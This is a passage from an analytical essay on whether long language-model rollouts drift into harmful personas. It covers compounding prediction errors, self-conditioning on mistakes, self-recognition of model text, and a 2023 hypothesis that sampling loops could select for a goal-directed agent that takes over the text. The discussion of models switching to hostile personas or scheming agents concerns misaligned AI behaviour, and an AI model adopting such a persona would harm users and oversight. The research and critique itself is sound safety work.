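Holtzman and colleagues measured such loops in 5,000 passages from GPT-2 Large, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding got stuck in 73.66% of passages, nucleus sampling at 0.95 in 0.36% and faithful sampling in 0.22%, compared with 0.28% of human texts. They also found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it cannot leave the loop once that token is the repeated one. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition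 In Repetition Out*, traced part of the problem to repetition in the training data, which went with more loops in the output.

Loops became less common in later chat models but returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. A small model trained to imitate a larger one looped in 30% of its greedy responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in what the small model learned.

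They propose a mechanism similar to the case of the fifty good openings. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and repeats an earlier remark 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the useful step from four other plausible ones, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 14%. Repeating the remark, still at 30%, is now the most probable action, so greedy decoding chooses it. In the same way, if a persona's good behaviour requires a different, hard-to-learn response to each request, greedy decoding could choose a simple stock response instead.

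Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the small models' responses were still longer than the teacher's, which suggests that the learning errors remained. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* describes repetitive traps even at a temperature of 1, where decoding can't be the cause, though its author is unsure how to interpret them.

### Probabilities after reinforcement learning

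Setting the temperature to 1 makes sampling faithful to the model's own probabilities, but after post-training those probabilities are no longer forecasts of what someone would write. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers reward good responses and penalise the model for moving away from its starting distribution P₀. With r(**x**) as the reward for a response and β as the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

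$$P_{\text{RL}}(\mathbf{x})\;\propto\;P_0(\mathbf{x})\,e^{r(\mathbf{x})/\beta}$$

If B starts at 25% and earns 4.6β less reward than A, training lowers it to about 0.3%. The new figure combines the original forecast with a preference for A, so it no longer estimates how often any writer would output B. A commenter on *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* suggested that a fine-tuned model's probabilities might instead measure something like goodness.

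The summed-risk test still applies, because it works for any probabilities the software samples from. It is less certain that each good reply should raise the good persona's odds by a calculable amount, because that amount was based on how often each persona writes such replies.

Karan and Du discuss evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks mostly sharpens the base model's distribution. The trained models' responses are concentrated among those the base model already gave high probability, and base models can solve more problems than trained models when both get many attempts at each. Karan and Du also sampled from a sharpened version of base models' distributions over whole texts, without further training, and nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. If post-training sharpens personas similarly, a trained assistant at a temperature of 1 may behave like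 its base model at a lower temperature. But the evidence comes mostly from mathematics, code and science problems, which have correct answers.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests more directly whether a post-trained model is still predicting its own character. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on artificial documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. A model that only predicted what Qwen3 would say should then assert the claim. Qwen3-32B did so to a moderate extent when the false belief was harmless and much less when the belief would harm the user. When the researchers put the information in the prompt instead, the model didn't adopt the belief at all.

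## Prediction errors that build up when a model continues its own text

Sampling at a temperature of 1 draws each token from the model's exact predicted probabilities, including any errors in them. Pre-training measures those errors only on text that people wrote, but a rollout soon consists mostly of the model's own text. A model that predicts human text almost perfectly can therefore still write text that no person would write.

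### A token that never occurs in the training text

Ryan Greenblatt gives an extreme example in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*. Suppose a developer adds a token that appears nowhere in the training text to a model's vocabulary, and alters the model so that it always gives this token a probability of 1%. All the other probabilities shrink by a factor of 0.99, so the loss on human text rises by

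$$-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01\ \text{nats per token}$$

When the altered model generates text, it has a 1% chance of producing the new token at each step. Half of its rollouts contain the token within 69 steps, and 99.996% contain it within 1,000.

When a model generates a token that never occurs in its training text, training does not constrain what it writes next. The loss is the same whether the model continues sensibly, repeats the token forever or adopts a harmful persona.

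Greenblatt's second example doesn't require any extra loss. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every training text are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which is easy to compute from those tokens but practically impossible to reverse. A model can check that the two parts match when it reads such a text, but when it writes one, it has to produce the hash first and then can't find 30 tokens that fit it. Its own text will almost always fail a check that training text always passes, so its behaviour after a failed check has no effect on its loss.

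Models like these can have a low loss, but training is unlikely to produce the first one, because every training example lowers the probability of a token that never appears. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model's behaviour on such improbable text depends on its architecture and training method, and can't be inferred from the loss. He also exempts a perfect predictor, whose rollouts have the same distribution as its training text.

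### How small errors add up

Let P be the true source of the training text and Q the model. The KL divergence between them over a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token:

$$D\big(P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\|\,Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}E_P\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

An average prediction error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens. If the total is K nats, the probability that a rollout contains only things that could occur in the source's text is at least e^(−K). The other rollouts could contain something that never occurs in that text.

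| Length at 0.001 nats per token | Total divergence | Largest possible share of rollouts that leave the source's range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 nats | 9.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 nat | 63% |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 nats | 99.995% |

The model with the extra token goes wrong as often as its total divergence allows. The limit is similar for events that are rare in the source but not impossible. With a total divergence of 0.1 nats, a switch that occurs in 1 in 1,000 of the source's texts could occur in up to about 10% of the model's rollouts.

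Most errors would be far less harmful than this. A model that slightly misjudges the odds between two synonyms adds to the total each time the choice comes up, without making harm any more likely, and such errors could account for all 10 nats. Over long texts, a low loss doesn't rule out frequent switches, but it gives no reason to expect them.

### When errors grow with length and when with its square

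During pre-training, a model sees only correct contexts, so it gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Researchers call this exposure bias. The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. For example, recordings of good drivers give a self-driving car few examples of how to get back on the road after drifting off it. Next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, which trains a program to predict the expert's next action.

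Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the cost of behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. If the learner has a probability ε of a mistake at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it is completely lost from then on, it makes n − t + 1 mistakes in a task of n steps. While a first mistake is still unlikely, the expected total is about

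$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon\,(n-t+1)\approx\frac{\varepsilon n^2}{2}$$

The table gives the expected number of bad steps when ε is 1 in 10,000.

| Steps | Recovers at once | Recovers after ten steps on average | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 3,680 |

Total error grows in proportion to the length of the text if the model recovers from its errors, even slowly, but with the square of the length if it never recovers. The quadratic growth continues until most rollouts contain an error. Nardo claims that the harmful persona stays, which would mean that conversations are a case without recovery.

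*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a measure called recoverability, the largest drop in performance that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When this drop is small, a learner that practises correcting its own mistakes can keep its total error proportional to the length of the sequence. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a well-known way to do this. The learner acts, the expert labels the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those labels. The paper tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

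By this measure, most conversations are recoverable. A good writer who took over after one abusive line could apologise and carry on. But if an agent has just deleted someone's files, even a good writer who took over may not be able to undo the damage.

Foster and colleagues also show that the error often need not grow with the square of length, even without such practice. They assume that the model is expressive enough to copy the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert is also deterministic, training with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, gives an error that grows at most in proportion to length. For an expert who acts partly at random, as a writer does, growth with the square of length can be unavoidable, though a condition similar to recoverability reduces the growth. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game,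 the learner's overall shortfall, measured on a scale that doesn't grow with length, did not increase on longer tasks. Results on small language tasks were similar but less clear.

This is consistent with the table of divergences, where the total grows with length, because the table holds the error per token fixed. In Foster and colleagues' setting, longer training texts supply more data, which lowers the error per token. That helps only if the training texts are as long as the rollouts.

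The assumption that the model can copy the source exactly is harder to accept for human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without it. They compare distributions over whole texts using the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. They construct cases where some model of the available kind is within a squared distance of ε² of the source, but next-token training finds one whose squared distance is at least a constant times

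$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon^2 n)$$

In those cases, a good model exists, but training produces one that gets worse as the text gets longer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness. Another estimator keeps the error within a constant multiple of the best possible at any length, but it is impractical to compute. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve such a constant for a simple class of models.

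The theorems give worst cases and don't measure how far a real language model's rollouts deteriorate. But they show that recovery is the important quantity, and experiments can measure it directly.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task simple enough that lack of knowledge couldn't explain failure. The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

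To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically cause a new one. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors.

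Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and compare it to drifting towards a personality that makes errors. In the mixture formula, a long list of wrong sums is evidence that the author is bad at arithmetic. An ideal predictor would therefore also predict more mistakes, so part of the effect may be sound inference from a misleading history.

They also looked for this pattern in records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks. By their estimate, about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. They chose the cases by hand and acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

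Newer models have the same problem on other tasks. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. The performance of models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance dropped by at least another 14%. Randomly chosen wrong answers also misled the models, so a mistake doesn't have to seem plausible to a model to mislead it.

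Mistakes can also take over a run suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with the context window filling up, so lost evidence probably isn't the main cause. The pattern is closer to the column without recovery than to a gradual decline. Smaller agents can get stuck on a single action, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that they repeat a call that has just failed. It links this to the kind of self-reinforcing repetition seen in text loops.

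Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by keeping only the most recent turns, which removed older mistakes from the history, but their task needed only the latest total. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested agents whose mistakes had lasting effects. The agents had to fill slots in a plan, such as the meals for a week. The researchers stopped each run after the agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same state with different versions of the history.

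The agent filled 66% of the next few slots correctly after a truthful note that named the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% after a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the history to show the agent entering the right value in the first place lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan. This test doesn't settle whether the recorded mistake did harm mainly by marking the agent as careless. If it did, hiding the mistake should have helped, but the false record also implied that the slot needed no more work.

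All of these experiments measure competence. A model that continues a series of incorrect sums might also continue a series of abusive replies, since both involve inferring an author from the text, but a tendency to make arithmetic errors is not a harmful persona. The experiments also don't test the hypothesis that long rollouts favour goal-directed personas.

### Recognising machine-written text

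The errors in a rollout can also reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose a reader knows how people write and how a certain model writes, and starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 that a person wrote the text. If each of the model's tokens adds an average of 0.01 nats of evidence for the model, 1,000 tokens add 10 nats, and the odds become about 22 to 1 that the model wrote it.

A model could be this reader and still be unable to correct the differences between its own probabilities and human ones as it writes. Checking can be easier than writing, as the hash example shows, and a mistake is often obvious only after it has been made.

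*‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, a blog post that Greenblatt cites, predicted that models would probably learn to recognise text from language models and might then imitate earlier models whose output appears in their training data. It also pointed out that the right continuation of such text is unclear. In terms of personas, "a language model wrote this" is one more hypothesis about the author. As this hypothesis becomes more probable, the model's predictions depend more on what it has learned about how AI systems behave, both from transcripts of helpful chatbots and from stories about machines that turn on their makers. A conversation between two models would contain even more evidence for this hypothesis, because neither side is human.

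Post-trained models respond differently to their own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models of between 27 and 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, as it read all the answers. Every model was least uncertain on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference. The difference was essentially absent in models of around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion. In OLMo-3-32B, it first appeared during fine-tuning on example responses, and only for text in the Assistant's turn. Later stages of post-training extended it to text in other positions.

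They traced part of the effect to how surprising each token is. If H is the entropy before a token and S is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, the change in entropy roughly follows

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\cdot\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

where a is positive. Outside the chat format, β is close to zero, so a token that is exactly as surprising as expected leaves the entropy unchanged. At the start of the Assistant's reply, β is strongly negative, and the model becomes more certain even after an ordinary token. A very surprising token pushes the other way. The first token of a switch is usually an improbable one, so the model should be less certain just after it, leaving more room for a return to good behaviour but also for further odd text.

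These results suggest that recognising its own text would usually tie a post-trained model more closely to the Assistant. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had its lowest entropy when it both wrote and read text as the default Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that when the same model was asked whether it had written a one-sentence summary, it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human-written ones. But it claimed its base model's summaries about as readily as its own, and gave a probability of only 0.05 for summaries it had written as a pirate. It seems to recognise the Assistant's voice more than its own authorship. If so, this recognition would no longer tie the model to the Assistant once a rollout had drifted into another voice, which is when it would be most useful.

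Neither study tested whether recognition makes later behaviour better or worse. G. and Lindsey add that they did not study agents, whose contexts mix the model's text with files and tool output.

Models' ability to recognize their own text also complicates the experiments on mistakes. G. and Lindsey wrote the first few words of some of Llama's answers, on a topic it might not have written about. When they asked whether someone else had written the opening, Llama's probability of correctly answering "yes" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. Sinha and colleagues used artificial answers, and most of the histories in Pakhomov and colleagues' study came from other models. The models in those experiments may have reacted partly to signs that the text wasn't theirs, so they could respond more or less strongly to mistakes they made themselves.

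### Training on rollouts and checking for errors

The main reply to Greenblatt's argument is that developers no longer train models only on human text. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own rollouts, including the contexts that its mistakes create. This makes the argument much weaker, because training does constrain what the model does after an odd token if that token appears in the training rollouts.

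The best evidence comes from Sinha and colleagues' tests of reasoning models. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking enabled stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the software removed their old reasoning from the context. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

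Longer tasks also provide indirect evidence. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growing length of tasks that agents can complete mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors.

Nam and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models whose performance fell, although it could use up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also failed to protect the small models they trained. Adding conversations with artificial mistakes to the training made performance after bad contexts 43–60% better than with the ordinary method, including on kinds of task absent from the training. So models can be taught to recover, but training on rollouts doesn't guarantee recovery unless the rollouts contain enough relevant mistakes.

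Asking a model to check itself is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each addition. This helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context windows, and their accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Rare switches are harder to train away than common mistakes. Suppose developers train on 10 million replies from a model's rollouts. A switch with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reply would occur about 1,000 times, giving the model plenty of practice at recovering. A switch with a risk of 1 in 100 million would probably never occur in training, but would occur about ten times in a billion replies to users. Developers could insert harmful replies into the training data, as Nam and colleagues did with wrong answers, but they would have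 to guess what a rare switch looks like.

Checking a persona also differs from checking a sum, because the harmful persona may write the review. If the context has raised that persona's probability to 90%, an ideal predictor that continues the same text with a review of its last reply will write the review as the harmful persona nine times out of ten. A second model, or the same model in a fresh context containing only the instructions and the reply, would not start from that 90% probability.

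## Whether errors favour harmful personas over other failures

A model whose predictions are slightly wrong might drift towards abuse, but it might equally drift towards dull prose, endless repetition or a fixation on some harmless topic. Anyone who expects the errors to lead to a harmful persona needs to explain why they would favour that outcome over the others. Nardo's post, its comments and a second blog post from the same year give three reasons.

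### One bad act against many good ones

One abusive reply can be decisive evidence that a persona is harmful, but it takes many polite replies to show that a persona is good. A commenter under Nardo's post argued that most imperfections in prediction would therefore disfavour the good persona, because many small updates are harder to keep track of than one large one.

Whether errors favour the harmful persona depends on how a real model's updates differ from the correct ones. The asymmetry alone doesn't favour it, because an ideal predictor has the same asymmetry and its average probability for the harmful persona stays constant. In the A/B example, underweighting all evidence favoured the harmful persona, but giving evidence double weight disfavours it. An A then lowers the harmful persona's probability from 0.50 to 0.20 and a B still raises it to 1, so the average after one output falls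 to 0.40. About 65% of rollouts then never switch, compared with 50% under exact updating.

The commenter's argument is strongest if models neglect small pieces of evidence. Suppose the harmful persona misbehaves once in 100 replies and the good one once in 10,000. A bad reply is then 4.6 nats of evidence against the good persona, and a good reply is 0.01 nats in its favour, so a model that updates exactly needs about 460 good replies to offset one bad one. If a model ignores any reply that provides less than 0.02 nats, no number of good replies will offset the bad one. But if a model caps the evidence from each reply at 1 nat, the bad reply counts as only 1 nat and about 100 good replies are enough.

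The evidence is mixed. Models updated too slowly on examples of personas, which hurts the good persona, but the larger models in the coin-flip tests were too confident in the more frequent side, which would help it. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' yes-or-no evaluations, found that a history of "no" verdicts shifted judgments 1.52 times as far as a history of "yes" verdicts on the same items. However, an evenly mixed history shifted them towards "no" almost as much as a history of "no" verdicts. Much of the asymmetry may therefore come from having earlier evaluations in the context, whatever their verdicts.

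*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) studies something closer to judging character. It ranked 229 acts by asking models which of two people, each described by one act, was morally better. It then tested how models judged people who had done several acts. The models mostly added the acts up, whereas in the human experiments it cites, the worst deed dominated and good deeds compensated only partly. If models add, enough good acts can outweigh a bad one, as they can under Bayes' rule. But judging a person is a different task from predicting what a speaker will write next.

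Evil characters seem easier to recognise than good ones. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), classifiers that inferred characters' moral alignment from their behaviour correctly identified 43.0% of evil characters and 30.5% of good ones. According to the paper, this is because evil characters break specific prohibitions, while good ones can act in countless ways and often look like neutral or rule-following characters. Confusing these groups matters little for safety, because a predictor that mistakes a good character for a rule-following one will still predict harmless text.

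Bad text can also shift several traits at once. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) repeatedly gave models stories of bullying, betrayal and abandonment, then looked for signs such as hostility, pessimism and reduced empathy. It reports a surprisingly coherent change in conversational style. But such stories are evidence of a bitter author, so even an ideal predictor might change its style. The result therefore doesn't show where a model's own errors would lead.

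### Betrayal and redemption in stories

Another commenter under Nardo's post argued that in fiction, a character who seems good is more likely to turn out to be a villain than a villain is to turn good. A third added that one harmful line might raise the harmful persona's probability to 0.95 at once, because hidden villains are so common. Returning to the good persona would then require a plot in which someone goes from good to bad and back, which is rarer. Recovery would be easier once the harmful line had dropped out of the context window, because an ordinary redemption story would then be enough.

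The harmful persona need not predominate even if stories contain more false friends than reformed villains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 characters first appear good and 300 of them turn out bad, while 1,000 first appear bad and 100 of them reform. False friends outnumber reformed villains three to one, but a character who first appears good has a 3% chance of changing, and one who first appears bad has a 10% chance. If a model switches to the harmful persona and back at these rates, its long-run share of harmful behaviour is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.10), or 23%.

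One reply to Nardo pointed out that a language model predicts authors, and authors rarely reveal wicked plans of their own. They also write inconsistent characters, have them wake from dreams, and show that the villain was following orders for the greater good. The commenter concluded that narrative conventions don't clearly make the harmful persona the end point.

The story argument is also mostly about the prior. An ideal predictor would reproduce betrayals as often as the training text warrants, so prediction errors add harm only if the model treats an ordinary conversation too much like fiction. Post-training may have the opposite effect. *Breaking the Assistant Mold* (2026) examined characters that two earlier methods had generated with language models. When asked about moral statements, the characters overwhelmingly agreed and took positive, prosocial positions, which the paper attributes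 partly to assistant training. This is some evidence that tuned models don't fill their stories with villains, but a character that only pretended to be friendly would also give prosocial answers.

### The selection hypothesis

*A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough*, a blog post from 2023, argues that the sampling loop itself could favour dangerous personas, even when the prompt describes only kind and helpful scientists. The argument has five steps:

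1. An ideal predictor is exempt, because sampling from its exact probabilities leaves the expected mix of simulated worlds unchanged.
2. A real model has limited processing power, so it learns shortcuts about which characters and details deserve attention. These shortcuts cause errors in consistent directions.
3. Training doesn't correct errors that build up only in the loop, because the model doesn't generate text during training.
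4. Some characters, or parts of characters, happen to influence the next word in ways that lead the model to give similar characters more weight later.
5. Over many steps these characters crowd out the others. The winners are increasingly aware of their situation and directed at goals, until one coherent agent controls the text. Its goals need not resemble those of the scientists in the prompt.

For example, a character who announces that the next two thousand pages will be an inner monologue may stop the story from moving on to anyone else.

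The post illustrates the feedback with a model that mentions green objects slightly more often than its training text did. When the model reads its own output, it might treat the green so far as enough and mention it less. Or it might infer that the writer loves green, mention it more, and end up writing about nothing else.

The author is not confident in these intuitions and is unsure how realistic the threat is, though some researchers called it plausible or likely. A footnote lists reasons the threat might not materialise. Models might be unable to simulate characters smarter than people, the text might become too clever for the model to treat as human-written, or the agents might vary in intelligence and never gain enough control.

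One commenter found the mechanism entirely plausible but mostly irrelevant, because people will deliberately run models as agents long before anyone creates one by accident. Another asked why a bias should grow without reinforcement, and suggested that overseers could notice a gradual change and correct it. A third argued that a model with fixed weights and a limited context window will keep making basic mistakes that it can't learn from. The author replied that context windows may grow and that an agent could keep notes.

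The post contains no mathematics, but a standard formula for selection shows what it requires. If the loop multiplies a persona's odds by an average of 1 + s at each token, then after t tokens

$$\text{odds}_t=\text{odds}_0\,(1+s)^t$$

A tiny advantage is enough to make an unlikely persona likely if it always favours the same kind of persona. A persona that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after about 13,800 tokens if its advantage per token, s, is 0.1%, and after about 138,000 if s is 0.01%. A shortcut that favours schemers in one scene and gossips in the next gives neither a lasting advantage.

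The last step is the weakest, because this kind of selection favours any text that makes similar text more probable, and a repeated phrase does that without awareness or goals. Repetition loops are common and well measured, whereas only intuition supports the idea that a goal-directed character would take over. The post also rules out these loops by assuming that the text doesn't deteriorate over a long run. Its third step is weaker now that developers train models on their own rollouts, although that training can't cover rollouts much longer than those it includes.

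### Incoherent and systematic errors

If long runs did select for coherent agents, we might expect a model's mistakes to become more consistent as it writes more. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the reverse. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

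Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers vary around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks covered science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

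Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

In an experiment that bears directly on the selection hypothesis, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. When the networks continued from their own steps, their error-incoherence rose over time. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Even networks trained to pursue a single goal strayed from it in long rollouts, so it seems less likely that a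 network without such training would start pursuing one by accident.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, which cause consistent errors that could dominate as models improve.

Their measure can't rule out rare harmful personas, however, because it compares rollouts with one another. Suppose a fraction p of rollouts adopt a harmful persona that pursues one goal from beginning to end, and the rest are good. If a harmful rollout scores 1 and a good one 0, the average is p, so with squared error

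$$\text{bias}^2=p^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=1-p$$

When p is 1%, the measure counts 99% of the error as incoherent, although every harmful rollout is perfectly coherent. Nardo's conjecture and the selection hypothesis are about consistency within a rollout. To test for this consistency, researchers could take rollouts that have just turned harmful, sample many continuations of each, and check whether the same kind of harm continues.

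### Assistants that recover

When Nardo wrote her post, training text contained few conversations with AI assistants, so models had to predict how such conversations go from little evidence. One commenter predicted that most of the problem would disappear once models had been trained on many dialogues in which the assistant corrects itself after small lapses and never becomes a villain. A model could then learn that the conventions of fiction don't apply to AI assistants.

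Such training would change what a lapse means. Suppose a steady assistant slips once in 1,000 replies and then carries on as before, while a disguised villain reveals itself with probability 1 in 100 at each reply and stays hostile. If the first reply is bad, an ideal predictor's probability for the villain depends on the prior:

| Villain's prior probability | After one bad reply |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
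| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The villain stays hostile, so the second column is also roughly the chance that the next reply is bad. If the prior puts enough weight on a steady assistant, the model almost always recovers from a single lapse in its next reply.

It is less clear that post-training supplies a prior of this kind. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had 15 models answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing various personas. Robustness, meaning how little a model's answers vary when it repeats the test in the same persona, differed more than tenfold between models. It did not depend on model size, and the Claude models were the most robust, so the paper attributes it to post-training. Susceptibility, meaning how much a model's answers change from one persona to another, differed far less between models, and the paper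 attributes it mainly to pre-training. Post-training may therefore make a model more consistent in whatever persona it has without making it much harder to move to another. If the persona is harmful, that consistency would hinder recovery.

*Drift No More?* (2025) offers better support for the recovery reply. It measured how far a model's responses diverged from those of a reference model at each turn. The divergence fluctuated around a limited level instead of growing steadily, and the paper's model of the process includes forces that reduce large divergences. This is good evidence that small lapses don't normally grow into large ones. But the average divergence can stay level even if one rollout in a thousand changes completely, and a model that recovers from small lapses may not recover once it has adopted a hostile persona.

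Recovery was only partial in the adversarial chats in *Learning from Mistakes*. About a third of the conversations contained an unsafe reply, and a safe reply later followed in fewer than half of those. Recoveries typically lasted three or four turns. The earlier figure of about two turns per misaligned episode leaves out conversations that never recovered, so it overstates how quickly the model returned to safe replies. However, the attackers usually moved to a new task after succeeding, so many conversations ended before the model had much chance to recover. Automatic classifiers also assigned the unsafe labels, and they often disagreed with human judgments.

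### The rates that would decide the matter

The earlier two-state model needs one addition here, because a rollout can also break down into repetition or nonsense. With a and b still the rates of turning harmful and recovering, let c and d be the same rates for broken text. If rollouts move between harmful and broken text only by way of good behaviour, the long-run shares are in the ratio

$$\text{harmful}:\text{broken}:\text{good}=\frac{a}{b}:\frac{c}{d}:1$$

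Suppose that at each step, normal text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming broken and a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming harmful. If neither state ever ends, 91% of rollouts end up broken and 9% harmful. But if broken text has a 1 in 10 chance of recovering at each step and harmful text only 1 in 1,000, rollouts spend 9% of the time harmful and 0.9% broken in the long run. So even when errors lead to broken text more often, a model can spend more time in a harmful persona if that persona is harder to leave.

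Researchers have estimated such rates for other behaviours. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models conversations made up of similar questions and recorded whether each answer showed a certain behaviour. The table converts their averages into rates per turn.

| Behaviour | Starts | Stops | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 62% | 26% | 70% |
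| False answers, TriviaQA | 32% | 56% | 36% |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 33% | 10% | 77% |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 30% | 11% | 73% |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 23% | 45% | 34% |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 11% | 75% | 13% |

Refusal was the most persistent behaviour, so persistence isn't limited to bad behaviour. Of the six tests, the two on refusal are the closest to harm, because they consist of requests that a model should usually decline. After a refusal, the models failed to refuse the next request about 10% of the time. After a failure to refuse, they refused the next one about 30% of the time, so a run of failures lasted about three turns on average.

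These rates partly reflect the similarity of neighbouring questions. The tendency to persist was much weaker in conversations that jumped between topics. Simhi and colleagues also found that a behaviour was more likely to continue after two or three turns in a row than after one, so a constant recovery rate is too simple.

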